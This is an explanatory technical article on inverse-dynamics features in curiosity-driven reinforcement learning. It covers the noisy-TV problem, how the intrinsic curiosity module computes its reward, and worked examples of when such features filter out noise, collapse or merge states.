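# Inverse-dynamics features in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning: filtering out what the agent cannot control

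## Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

Inverse-dynamics features are the encoding of observations that a neural network develops as it learns to infer, from two successive observations, which action an agent took between them. They are best known for their use in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, where an agent is rewarded whenever events differ from its predictions. Because random noise never becomes predictable, the agent can keep collecting this reward by watching it while learning nothing. In 2017, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed measuring prediction error in inverse-dynamics features instead of raw images, reasoning that these features should contain no information about things the agent's actions cannot affect.

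Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, the learner, called the agent, receives an observation from its environment, often an image from a video game, and selects an action using a rule called the policy. The environment then produces the next observation. In the fuller account in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent also keeps an internal state that it updates with each observation. To simplify, researchers often assume that the latest observation shows everything relevant about the environment, which is why many papers use "state" to mean "observation". Some steps also bring a reward, a number that the task's designers attach to the outcomes they want. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards.

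An agent struggles to learn when the reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step earns zero. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a navigation task based on the game Doom, with nine rooms joined by corridors and four possible actions. The agent earns +1 for finding a vest and zero otherwise. Even an optimal policy needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room. An untrained agent moving more or less at random will hardly ever get that far, and until it does, everything it tries earns the same zero, so the reward gives it nothing to learn from. In a similar nine-room maze, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found that an agent trained only on the task's reward did not reach the goal in any trial.

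### Prediction error as a reward

One remedy is a second reward that the agent computes for itself. This is the intrinsic reward, as opposed to the extrinsic reward that comes with the task. Training then maximises a weighted sum of the two,

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ,

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic one and β a weight that the researcher chooses. If the task offers no reward at all, the intrinsic part does all the work.

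Curiosity rewards come from a forward model, a network that predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. In the simplest design, the intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next observations. Later versions predict an encoding of the next observation instead.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced this arrangement in 1990. His later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), describes it as a contest between two networks, in which one minimises the error that the other maximises. While a corridor is new, the forward model predicts it poorly, so the agent earns reward for walking down it. Each walk gives the model more data about the corridor, so the error shrinks, and before long some other course of action earns more. The agent therefore keeps moving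 into places it has not yet learned, without anyone having to specify where the vest is.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the model may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity that the prediction requires, or training may fail to find the best predictor the network could represent. The reasoning above assumes that large errors come from the first cause, which is the only one that makes prediction error a sensible guide to exploration.

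### A corridor and a screen

In a very small example of the problem, each observation is one pixel, dark (0) or bright (1), and the forward model starts by predicting 0.5 everywhere.

In the corridor, a step forward always produces a bright pixel. The first prediction is off by 0.5, so the agent receives the squared error, 0.25, as its reward. Suppose that training after each visit halves the remaining gap. The prediction moves to 0.75 and then to 0.875, and the reward falls to 0.0625 and then to about 0.016. By the tenth visit, the reward is roughly one millionth. The rewards over infinitely many visits would add up to one third.

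Now put the agent in front of a screen whose single pixel depends on a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step. A prediction of 0.5 misses by 0.5 whichever way the coin falls, so the reward is again 0.25, and training cannot bring it down. For any prediction p, the expected squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)².

The best prediction is p = 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25, the variance of the coin. The agent gets more reward from two steps in front of the screen than from the corridor in its whole life, and a hundred steps in front of the screen give it 25. To get as much reward anywhere else, it would have to find something completely new at every step.

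The right-hand side of that equation separates two kinds of error. The term (p − 0.5)² is reducible error, also called epistemic uncertainty, which more experience would remove. The 0.25 is irreducible error, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model is trained on. The initial error is entirely reducible in the corridor and entirely irreducible in front of the screen, where the prediction is already 0.5. Yet the agent's first reward is the same in both places, so a single error is not enough to tell which kind it is.

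The same holds for larger observations. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic* that a model trained on squared error approaches the average of the outcomes that can follow, and that further training cannot remove the error due to scatter around that average. This minimum error grows with the size of the picture, and two hundred coin-toss pixels leave a squared error of 50 at every step. Changing the measure of surprise does not help. If the forward model outputs probabilities and the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, even a perfect model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the transition, as Burda and colleagues note. The agent will therefore seek out the transitions with the most entropy.

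Whether prediction error is irreducible depends partly on the model. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, gives the example of the digits of π. A very short program can compute them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited window of earlier digits can do no better than guess the next one. A screen showing the digits in order would keep a small forward model's error high, as coin flips would, even though the sequence is deterministic. Bhaskara and Wang therefore include in their floor any error that a particular network cannot eliminate in practice. The agent behaves the same way whether the error comes from chance or from the model's limits, because the reward doesn't fall.

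### From white noise to a remote control

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber observed that in a partly random environment, a controller rewarded for prediction error will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable". In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he compared an agent facing "a screen full of white noise" with one that always stays in the dark. Neither has anything to learn, because the agent in the dark can already predict everything and the noise on the screen can't be predicted at all. *Formal Theory* repeats the comparison. Pathak and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber for the example, but make the screen a television.

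Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching tree leaves move in a breeze. The breeze is hard to model, and the pixel position of each leaf is even harder to predict, so the pixel prediction error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching something that has no bearing on anything it might do. They call this an "artificial curiosity trap". They add that rewarding rarely visited states, the main alternative to rewarding prediction error, has the same problem, because every frame of white noise is new to the agent.

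The 1991 paper proposed rewarding improvement in the forward model's predictions instead of the size of their errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching a screen on which the model never improves. In a toy world of 100 states with partly random responses, Schmidhuber reported that the model's error fell up to ten times faster this way than with random search. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of the idea but set it aside because they saw "no known computationally feasible mechanisms" for measuring learning progress. That was a strong claim, given that the toy experiment had worked. A year later, Burda and colleagues said more mildly that such methods tend to need a lot of computation, which makes them hard to scale. Pathak and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the forward model has to predict. Their intrinsic curiosity module measures the error only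 in inverse-dynamics features.

### Three kinds of noise

The name "noisy-TV problem" covers two versions of the thought experiment. In Schmidhuber's version, the screen shows noise whatever the agent does. Burda and colleagues describe a television that changes channel at random when the agent takes an action, and they later built one into their maze. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) likewise defines the problem by a screen that flips to a random image every time the agent takes a particular action. The two versions are much the same test for raw prediction error, but very different tests for a method that sorts observations by what the agent can affect.

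*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still calls robust exploration near noisy televisions an open problem. It distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control. The first case can be divided further by whether the agent can choose to be near the television, which makes three cases in total.

Some noise is present wherever the agent goes, such as static across a strip of every image. In expectation, it adds the same amount to the reward at every step, which in the one-pixel example is 0.25 both in the corridor and elsewhere. If all episodes last equally long, this constant does not change which of two policies gets more reward. The noise still does harm indirectly. The forward model uses capacity on the static, and with most kinds of noise the error also fluctuates from step to step, which can hide the small differences that should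 guide the agent. And if an episode ends as soon as the agent finds the goal, as in the Doom task, a steady reward per step can make it worthwhile for the agent to avoid the goal.

Other noise stays in one place, like a television left on in one room or a tree outside one window, and the agent meets it only by going there. The agent cannot control this noise, but its policy determines whether the agent sees it. In the trap Schmidhuber described, the reward stays high in that place while it falls everywhere else, so a policy that maximises reward takes the agent there and keeps it there.

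Static that follows the agent and a television left running are both uncontrolled noise, because the agent's actions don't affect the randomness. Agent-triggered noise is randomness that one of the agent's own actions sets off. When an agent tosses a coin, for example, it chooses to toss but doesn't control the result. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses the term "action-dependent noisy TVs" for devices that produce this kind of noise. If a button that changes the television's image works from anywhere, the agent doesn't need to find the right room, and each press brings a new image and a new prediction error. As *BAMDP Shaping* points out, watching these images gives the agent no valuable information. The forward model's error is nevertheless highest there and never decreases.

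Pathak and colleagues instead divided everything that can change an observation, not only noise, into three groups: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle that another agent drives, and things that it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. They argued that good features for curiosity should represent the first two groups and not respond to the third. Static and an unattended television clearly belong in the third group. A television with a remote control is harder to place, because the agent controls when the picture changes but not what it changes to.

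## How the intrinsic curiosity module computes its reward

Pathak and colleagues wanted a training task that would produce suitable features in any environment, because features chosen by hand for one game, such as the positions of the player and the enemies, would have to be chosen again for the next. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from successive observations. The movement of leaves in a breeze does not help with this task, so the network has, in their words, "no incentive" to represent the leaves.

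The features are meant to represent both what the agent controls and what else can affect it, but training them to predict the agent's action works better for the first. For example, a car driven by someone else can run the agent over, but the car's position usually reveals little about which action the agent took. Burda and colleagues note that the features may omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect.

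### From poking objects to curiosity

Researchers had already used inverse models to learn features. Pathak and colleagues cite two papers from 2015 that did so for recognition tasks. The closest predecessor of their module is a robotics project that included Pulkit Agrawal, one of Pathak's co-authors.

In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a Baxter robot poke 16 different objects on a table over 100,000 times, over more than 400 hours. The robot recorded an image before and after each poke. From the two images, a network learned to infer where the robot had poked, at what angle and how far. Given images of the current and desired arrangements of the table, the trained network could then plan a poke to bring the first closer to the second.

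Agrawal and colleagues also wanted a forward model that predicts features rather than pixels. If someone pushes a glass jar off a table, it is easier and more useful to predict that the jar will break than to predict how every shard will look. Features can leave out that detail, but the group pointed out that a network cannot learn them from the forward model's error alone, because it can reduce the error to zero by setting every feature to zero. They therefore trained the inverse and forward models on the same features, giving the inverse model's loss full weight and the forward model's loss a weight of 0.1.

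In that project the forward model was a regulariser, an extra constraint that helps a network generalise beyond its training data. Agrawal and colleagues tested it in a simulation with a single red rectangle to push. After 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, the joint model got closer to the goal in fewer pokes than an inverse model trained alone. After 100,000 examples, the two did about equally well.

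The intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, keeps this pair of models but uses the forward model's error as the agent's reward.

### One step of training

At time t, the policy selects an action aₜ based on the observation sₜ, and the environment returns the next observation, sₜ₊₁. The encoder φ is a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, called its features. It processes both observations with the same weights, which gives φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).

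The inverse model takes these two lists and outputs a probability for each available action. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the agent really took:

L_I = −log p(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁)).

The forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ, and outputs a prediction of the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). Its loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the features that the encoder produced from the real observation:

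L_F = ½ ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

The intrinsic reward is the same quantity multiplied by a scaling factor η:

rⁱₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖² = η L_F.

The agent adds this to whatever reward the task provides, and the policy learns from the sum, rₜ. Pathak and colleagues write the whole training problem as one formula:

minimise −λ E[Σ rₜ] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F.

The β in this formula, unlike the one in r = rᵉ + β rⁱ, divides the weight between the inverse and forward losses. At the published value of 0.2, the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss. The other weight, λ, is 0.1 and scales the policy's objective relative to these two losses.

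The inverse loss trains the encoder φ to keep any detail that helps distinguish actions. The forward loss, where it can influence φ, favours features whose next values can be predicted from the current features and the action. The policy's term does not train φ, because policy-learning methods of this kind treat each reward as a fixed number and adjust only the action probabilities.

The intrinsic reward is η times the forward loss L_F, so the forward error appears in the training objective twice, with opposite signs. The policy is trained to increase the error, and the forward model is trained to reduce it. Schmidhuber's method also trained two networks against each other this way, but it predicted raw observations instead of features.

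### A transition in numbers

Suppose φ has only two features, η is 1 and the agent has four actions. The agent moves forward, and the features change from (0.2, 1.0) to (0.9, 0.4). The inverse model gives "forward" a probability of 0.7 and each of the other actions 0.1, so L_I is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Assigning equal probability to all four actions would give a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

From (0.2, 1.0) and "forward", the forward model predicts (0.5, 0.8). The actual next features are (0.9, 0.4), so each prediction is off by 0.4. The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the reward is half of that, 0.16. If the agent returns to this state after more training and the model now predicts (0.8, 0.5), each prediction is off by 0.1 and the reward falls to 0.01.

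The agent's view might also include the earlier screen of two hundred coin-toss pixels. If the forward model predicted pixels, the screen's irreducible error of 50 would produce a reward of 25 at every step. If φ ignores the screen, the reward is still 0.16 on the first visit and 0.01 on later visits. But φ has to ignore the screen almost completely. A third feature that copied just one of those pixels would add at least 0.125 to the expected reward on every visit, more than twelve times the 0.01 reward for the familiar transition.

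The example also keeps φ fixed, whereas in practice the encoder keeps learning from the agent's newest experience. The features of a given observation therefore change over time, which changes what the forward model has to predict and can make a familiar place somewhat surprising again. Burda and colleagues argue that good features for curiosity should be compact, sufficient (containing all the important information) and stable (changing as little as possible during training). They rate inverse-dynamics features as compact and possibly sufficient, but not stable.

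### Why the features do not collapse

If the encoder learned only from the forward loss, it could give every observation the same features. The forward model would then predict those features perfectly, so the intrinsic reward would be zero everywhere and would not encourage the agent to explore.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an inverse model to prevent this collapse and explains why this works. When the features are constant, the inverse model receives the same input for every transition, so it can only give one fixed answer. In the paper, actions are continuous and the loss is the squared error, so the best fixed answer is the average action, which leaves a loss equal to the variance of the actions. To reduce the loss further, the encoder has to produce features that differ between observations in ways related to the action.

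The same argument applies to discrete actions, as in Doom. The best fixed prediction is the frequency of each action, and the remaining loss is the entropy of those frequencies. If the agent uses four actions equally often, the loss is ln 4, or 1.39, which becomes 1.11 after weighting by 0.8. An encoder that makes the actions recognisable can remove much of this loss but adds some forward error.

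How much protection this gives depends on what the agent does. If the policy moves forward 97% of the time and chooses each of the other three actions 1% of the time, the entropy is only about 0.17, so a constant encoder adds very little to the inverse loss. The protection also depends on whether the actions have visibly different results. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) tests an inverse model with a squared-error loss as the safeguard in a jointly trained system. It performed strongly on three tasks, but on a fourth, Reacher, the features collapsed in two of three training runs. The proposed explanation is that when different actions lead to similar images, the inverse loss resists collapse only weakly, while the forward loss still falls whenever the features shrink. A loss that requires the model to pick the true action out of several alternatives gave a stronger barrier to collapse. In Doom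 and Mario, ICM's inverse model also chooses from a list of actions, so it is probably closer to this stronger version.

The features can shrink without collapsing completely. Dividing every feature by ten makes the forward loss a hundred times smaller, and the inverse model can compensate by multiplying its input weights by ten. The inverse loss therefore does not fix the scale of the features or of the reward computed from them. In their 2018 experiments, Burda and colleagues normalised the features inside the encoder and divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the agent's returns varied.

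### Whether the forward loss reaches the encoder

The forward loss can collapse the features only if it can change the encoder. A network learns by computing gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce a loss. The gradient of the forward loss passes back through the forward model and into the encoder, unless the programmer blocks it before it reaches the encoder.

The 2017 paper is ambiguous about whether the forward error trains the encoder, φ. Its combined formula minimises L_F over all the parameters, including the encoder's, so the forward error would help train φ. But when Pathak and colleagues introduce the forward model, they describe L_F as the loss that trains that model's parameters, and they do not mention any effect on the encoder.

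In the code that Burda and colleagues released in 2018, the forward model is defined in *dynamics.py*. There, "stop_gradient" keeps the forward loss's gradient from reaching the encoder through either the features that the model receives or the features that it has to predict. In the 2018 experiments, the forward loss could therefore neither collapse φ nor remove unwanted information from it.

Whether the gradient of the forward loss L_F reaches the encoder affects how the encoder handles noise. Suppose one feature flips at random, like a coin toss. The forward model can never predict it, so the feature adds a fixed amount to L_F. If the gradient reaches the encoder, training can reduce the loss by removing that feature, provided the inverse model does not need it. If it does not, only the inverse loss can remove the feature, and only to the extent that the noise makes actions harder to recognise.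 An encoder starts with random weights and initially responds to nearly everything in view, including noise, so noise that does not interfere with recognising actions can remain in the features.

Ivashkov and colleagues trained the encoder on both losses, and one of their tests fits this account. The images showed a single dot on a white canvas, and the actions moved the dot in two dimensions. The encoder's output had 64 dimensions, but after training, two of them accounted for essentially all the variation.

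### The networks of 2017

Pathak and colleagues used small networks. They converted each colour frame to a 42 × 42 pixel grey image and stacked it with the previous three frames, so that a single observation also shows movement. The encoder has four convolution layers, which slide small filters across an image. Each layer has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels that move two pixels at a time, so the height and width roughly halve at each layer, from 42 to 21, 11, 6 and 3. The last layer's 3 × 3 × 32 outputs are the 288 features.

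In the original module, the inverse model joins the features of the two observations and passes them through a layer of 256 units to four outputs, one for each action in Doom. The forward model takes 288 features and the action, and also has a layer of 256 units before its 288 outputs. The 2018 forward model in *dynamics.py* is considerably deeper and receives the action again at every layer. The version of the module in Ray's reinforcement learning library keeps the original 288 features, 256 hidden units, β = 0.2 and learning rate of 0.001 as defaults, and sets η to 1.

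The policy does not use φ. It reads the same stacked frames through its own four convolution layers, then a layer that carries information from one step to the next. Pathak and colleagues trained it with A3C, using twenty copies of the agent to gather experience in parallel. Burda and colleagues used PPO instead, but their policy also works directly from pixels. The module can therefore keep noise out of the reward but not out of the policy's input, so an agent with static across part of its view still has to learn to act despite it.

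### Results without added noise

Pathak and colleagues varied how far the agent started from the vest it had to find in the Doom task. In the easiest version, it started at one of 17 random locations. It started 270 steps from the vest in the "sparse" version and 350 steps away in the "very sparse" one. They compared ICM with A3C alone and with a variant that predicted pixels and had no inverse model, and trained each method three times.

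| Version | A3C alone | Pixel curiosity | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | failed | learned about as fast as ICM | learned quickly |
| Very sparse | never succeeded | never succeeded | perfect score in 66% of runs |

With three runs per method, 66% presumably means two of the three. The inverse model made a decisive difference only in the hardest version, and that result rests on very little data. Pixel curiosity also did worse than ICM in the easiest version. Pathak and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent started among many different wall textures, which make pixels harder to predict. If so, ICM did better because it predicts something simpler than an image, which would help whether or not its features filter out what the agent cannot control. A separate run of the sparse version, with white noise over part of the screen, tested the filtering directly.

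In the sparse version, VIME, which rewards an agent for information gained about the environment's dynamics, reached an average score of 46%, against 100% for ICM. The VIME figures came from another group's work and a different policy-learning method, so the gap does not reflect the difference in rewards alone. Pathak and colleagues also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions in the same version. None of those agents found the vest, so not just any fluctuating reward would have been enough.

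The 2017 experiments did not test ICM with an untrained encoder, so they could not show how much the inverse model contributes beyond making the prediction target smaller. Burda and colleagues made that comparison a year later, using agents that received only curiosity rewards. Pixel prediction did badly in all the environments where they compared features. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in only 55% of the Atari games, so much of the advantage over pixels seems to come from predicting compact features of almost any kind. Training the features appeared to help more when the agent moved to new surroundings. After learning on one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, agents with either kind of features carried their skills over to a similar-looking level, but only those with inverse-dynamics features did so when the colours changed from day to night.

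In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that this happened because an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game, where its curiosity reward runs out. The agent could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because crossing it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

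On the third level, the trained agent covered an average distance of 319 on the paper's scale without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average dropped to 98. The agent had reached a point it could not get past, and the forward model already predicted everything before that point well. With almost no reward left to learn from, the policy slowly deteriorated, which the paper compares to boredom.

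## What predicting actions keeps in the features and what it discards

Bayes' rule shows what information a perfect inverse model would use, which helps determine what the encoder φ has to keep and what it can discard.

### The best possible inverse model

Let s and s′ be the observations before and after an action. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the environment then produces s′. The best possible inverse model outputs the true probability of each action given both observations:

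p(a | s, s′) = π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, b).

The sum runs over all available actions b and makes the probabilities add up to one. An action is likely if the policy often chooses it in s and it often leads to s′.

Suppose that each observation shows a controlled part c, such as the agent's position, and noise n, such as the leaves outside a window. The leaves may move in a regular way, so n′ can depend on n. But actions affect only c, and the two parts do not affect each other. The probability of the next observation is then a product:

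p(s′ | s, a) = p(c′ | c, a) p(n′ | n).

The factor p(n′ | n) is the same for every action, so it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction:

p(a | s, s′) = π(a | c, n) p(c′ | c, a) / Σ_b π(b | c, n) p(c′ | c, b).

The new noise, n′, no longer appears. The old noise, n, appears only in the policy, so it also drops out if the policy doesn't depend on it. A perfect inverse model then needs only the controlled part.

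Efroni, Misra and colleagues proved a closely related result in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). They give the example of an agent walking past a pond with a camera that picks up ducks, ripples and changing light as well as the path. Lamb, Islam and colleagues extended the result to observations any number of steps apart in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022). Both groups assume that every observation contains enough information to work out both what the agent controls and what it doesn't. The proofs don't apply if, for example, static hides the agent's position.

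The cancellation also depends on the other assumptions. If an action changes the noise, the factor becomes p(n′ | n, a) and does not cancel, so noise that the agent can trigger needs separate treatment. If the "noise" changes where the agent ends up, as a gust of wind does to a drone, the inverse model needs information about the wind to infer the action from the drone's movement. The filter is working as intended in this case, since Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include whatever affects the agent.

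### When the policy reacts to the noise

The policy can also bring noise back into the features. Suppose the agent is in a dead end where neither "left" nor "right" moves it. Both actions have the same result, so p(c′ | c, a) cancels too and only π(a | c, n) is left. The inverse model can then do no better than predict the policy's action probabilities, which may depend on the noise n.

A screen next to the agent is bright or dark with equal probability. The policy chooses "left" 90% of the time when the screen is bright and 10% of the time when it is dark. An inverse model with no information about the screen has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With that information, the loss falls to 0.33. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record the screen, even though the agent cannot influence it.

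In an open corridor, "left" and "right" lead to different places, so the agent's movement reveals which action it took. The screen adds no information, however strongly the policy responds to it. A policy that reacts to noise is therefore a problem mainly where moves are blocked or have uncertain results. In Efroni and colleagues' counterexample, a random bit fixed at the start of the episode determines which of two actions the policy takes. Each action only sometimes has its usual effect, so only the bit identifies the action with certainty.

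A policy that acts at random meets the condition automatically, and Lamb and colleagues used one for much of their data. A curious agent's policy may not meet it. In ICM, the policy takes the raw frames as input, including the noise, and learns from a reward that may also depend on the noise. In principle, this could create a feedback loop in which noise left in φ affects the reward, the policy learns to respond to the noise, and the noise then helps the inverse model predict actions. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

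### No incentive is not a penalty

When these conditions hold, Pathak and colleagues are right that the encoder has no incentive to represent the noise, because doing so would not reduce the inverse loss. But representing the noise would not increase the loss either. An encoder that copied the entire image into its features would still allow perfect predictions, because the inverse model could use only the controlled part. Lamb and colleagues note that, without an extra restriction, the encoder in their own method could return the observation unchanged.

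Suppose φ has two features, the agent's position and the brightness of a pixel that is set by a coin toss. The inverse model soon learns to give the brightness a weight of zero. The gradient to that feature passes back through this weight, so it is also zero. From then on, the inverse loss does nothing to remove the brightness from φ, and noise that was in φ before training can stay there.

The curiosity reward includes the forward model's error on every feature, including any that the inverse model ignores. ICM's 288 features also leave plenty of room for unwanted information, since they are far more than it needs to represent the agent's position and direction in a Doom maze.

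*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of features in an agent for Atari games, and acknowledges that they may contain other information "as long as it can be easily ignored by our simple classifier". Training included a very small penalty on the size of the network's weights, which at least slightly favours dropping useless inputs. Limited data can have a similar effect, because an inverse model that relies on accidental patterns in the noise will do worse on new transitions. In ICM, the forward loss penalises unpredictable features directly, but only if its gradient reaches the encoder.

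Several groups decided that they needed something stronger:

- Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, added an information bottleneck, a term in the loss that penalises the encoder for every bit of information it passes on. They adjusted its strength so that the action-prediction loss stayed the same as without it. The encoder then had to discard as much as it could without making the predictions worse.
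- Lamb and colleagues combined a bottleneck of this kind with a limited list of discrete codes. Every observation has to take one of the codes, so there is little room for background detail.
- Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, divided the features into a controllable and an uncontrollable part. A second network tried to reconstruct the uncontrollable part from the controllable one, and they trained the encoder to make it fail.

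Kooi and colleagues' main method trains the controllable part with a forward model instead of an inverse model, but uncontrollable details can still get in. These details are equally easy to predict with or without the action, so the forward loss doesn't penalize including them. In a game with a paddle and a falling ball, the paddle's position needs only one number. When Kooi and colleagues allowed two, the adversarial term kept the ball's position from having much effect on either.

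The original module has none of these devices, so the claim that it filters out noise depends on how training goes as well as on the Bayes argument.

### What trained features contain

Researchers can test what features contain by freezing the encoder and training a small model, called a probe, to predict a known quantity from the encoder's output. Badia and colleagues trained a linear probe for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player moves through many rooms, collecting keys and opening doors. They trained the probe while the agent was learning, without letting the probe's errors change the encoder.

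The probe located the player to within about 12 units, less than 10% of the range. This error stayed roughly constant as the agent discovered new rooms, so the encoding of position seems to carry over to unfamiliar places. The probe also misidentified the room slightly more than 20% of the time, compared with 96% for random guessing.

Badia and colleagues remark that nothing specifically encourages the features to include the room. That may be slightly too strong, because a room's walls and ladders determine what an action does there, and the inverse model can use that information. Still, most moves can be recognised without identifying the exact room. The probe result is encouraging for exploration, because a new room can look new in the features. But it also shows that the features can hold information that is hardly needed to minimise the inverse loss, and they could hold noise in the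 same way.

The learned features seem to have represented the number of keys less well. When Badia and colleagues replaced them with a hand-made description that included the keys, and kept the agent's memory for three episodes, the agent tried different combinations of keys and doors, which it did not do with the learned features. They suspect that the learned features represented the keys too weakly, but they inferred this from the agent's behaviour and did not probe the features for it.

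Kooi and colleagues obtained a less favourable result. Their environment generates a new maze every time, from more than 25 million possible layouts. The controllable features are two numbers, enough to represent the agent's position, and the uncontrollable features are a 6 × 6 map meant to represent the walls. With their usual forward loss, the plotted features formed a recognisable grid of positions. When they replaced it with an inverse loss, the grid disappeared. The same position no longer always gave the same controllable features, which suggests that these features also contained information about the walls.

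They then froze each encoder and trained an agent on top of it to find a key in the maze. Over five runs, the agent performed poorly with the encoder trained with the inverse loss. With the one trained with the forward loss, it did about as well as a network trained on the task from start to finish.

They attribute this to blocked moves looking alike. If the agent can only move left, then "right", "up" and "down" all leave it where it is. Under a random policy, the formula above gives each of the three a probability of one third, so even a perfect inverse model has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, on those transitions. A forward model avoids this problem because it receives the action as input and only has to predict that the agent will stay put.

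The comparison tests ICM only indirectly, because other losses were also shaping the encoder, and Kooi and colleagues judged the structure of the features by looking at plots. But it does show that an inverse loss can give disordered features even in a simple maze with no random noise.

### Nine cells in a ring

The inverse loss can also let the encoder discard information that exploration depends on. Suppose nine cells, numbered 0 to 8, form a ring, each with a different picture on the wall, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. If φ ignores the pictures and gives only the remainder when the cell's number is divided by 3, cells 0, 3 and 6 have the same features, as do cells 1, 4 and 7, and cells 2, 5 and 8.

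The inverse model can still identify every action. The agent moved right if the remainder went up by one (counting 2 to 0 as going up), moved left if it went down by one, and stayed if it did not change. The loss is therefore zero, as it would be if φ recorded the cell itself.

For the curiosity reward, however, most of the ring has vanished. Suppose the forward model learns every combination of feature and action after one visit, and the agent has already tried all the moves between cells 0, 1 and 2. It now leaves this area and keeps walking right:

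| Real move | Change in the feature | Already learned? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 0 | no |
| 3 to 4 | 0 to 1 | yes, from the move 0 to 1 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 to 2 | yes, from the move 1 to 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 2 to 0 | yes, from the move 2 to 3 |

The agent earns a reward for entering cell 3 but none for the rest of the way round, although every picture it sees there is new. The ring has 27 combinations of cell and action but only nine of feature and action. Once the forward model has learned those nine, exploring further earns the agent no reward.

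Lamb and colleagues give a similar example, a cycle of six states in which a one-step inverse model that treats opposite states as the same still makes no errors. According to Efroni and colleagues, *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) had already described this problem for environments with a random starting state. Efroni and colleagues showed that it can happen even when the starting state is fixed and nothing is random.

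Their argument concerns states that cannot both be reached in one step from the same place. In the ring, the agent can get to cell 0 from cells 8, 0 and 1, and to cell 3 from cells 2, 3 and 4. An inverse model that is given the agent's exact starting cell therefore never needs to distinguish cell 0 from cell 3, and can predict the action equally well if they have the same features. ICM also uses φ for the starting observation, which makes merging somewhat harder, but the remainders are still enough to predict the action. Efroni and colleagues also show that merging can defeat exploration. An agent that plans one route to each learned state will go to one of the merged places and may never visit the other.

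Rakelly and colleagues constructed a case in which merging states also harms the agent's ability to act. Two states require different actions, but the inverse model can identify every action even if both states have the same features. A policy that receives only those features achieves half of the best possible return. Requiring the features to predict the current reward as well does not help if the two states have the same reward.

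A case like that would cause a different problem for ICM. From the merged features, the same action sometimes leads to one result and sometimes to another, and the forward model cannot predict which. If the two results are equally common and differ by 1 in a single feature, the irreducible error is the same as for a coin-toss pixel, even though nothing in the environment is random. So merging can remove the reward for new places, as it does in the ring, or create a permanent reward for a familiar one.

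The problem has also appeared on a real robot. Lamb and colleagues collected six hours of images of a robot arm moving at random between nine positions in a virtual grid, where walls blocked some of the moves. A television, flashing lights and toy birds were in the background. The one-step inverse model discarded the background, as the Bayes argument predicts, but it also merged the three positions in the middle row. A probe could recover the arm's true position only 86.75% of the time.

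Efroni and colleagues found much the same in a combination-lock task, where the agent has to find a long sequence of correct actions. Noise reduced the accuracy of the inverse-model features only slightly, and it hurt the accuracy of a rival method, based on telling real transitions from fake ones, much more. But the inverse-model features were already poor without noise, because they did not reliably separate two different states.

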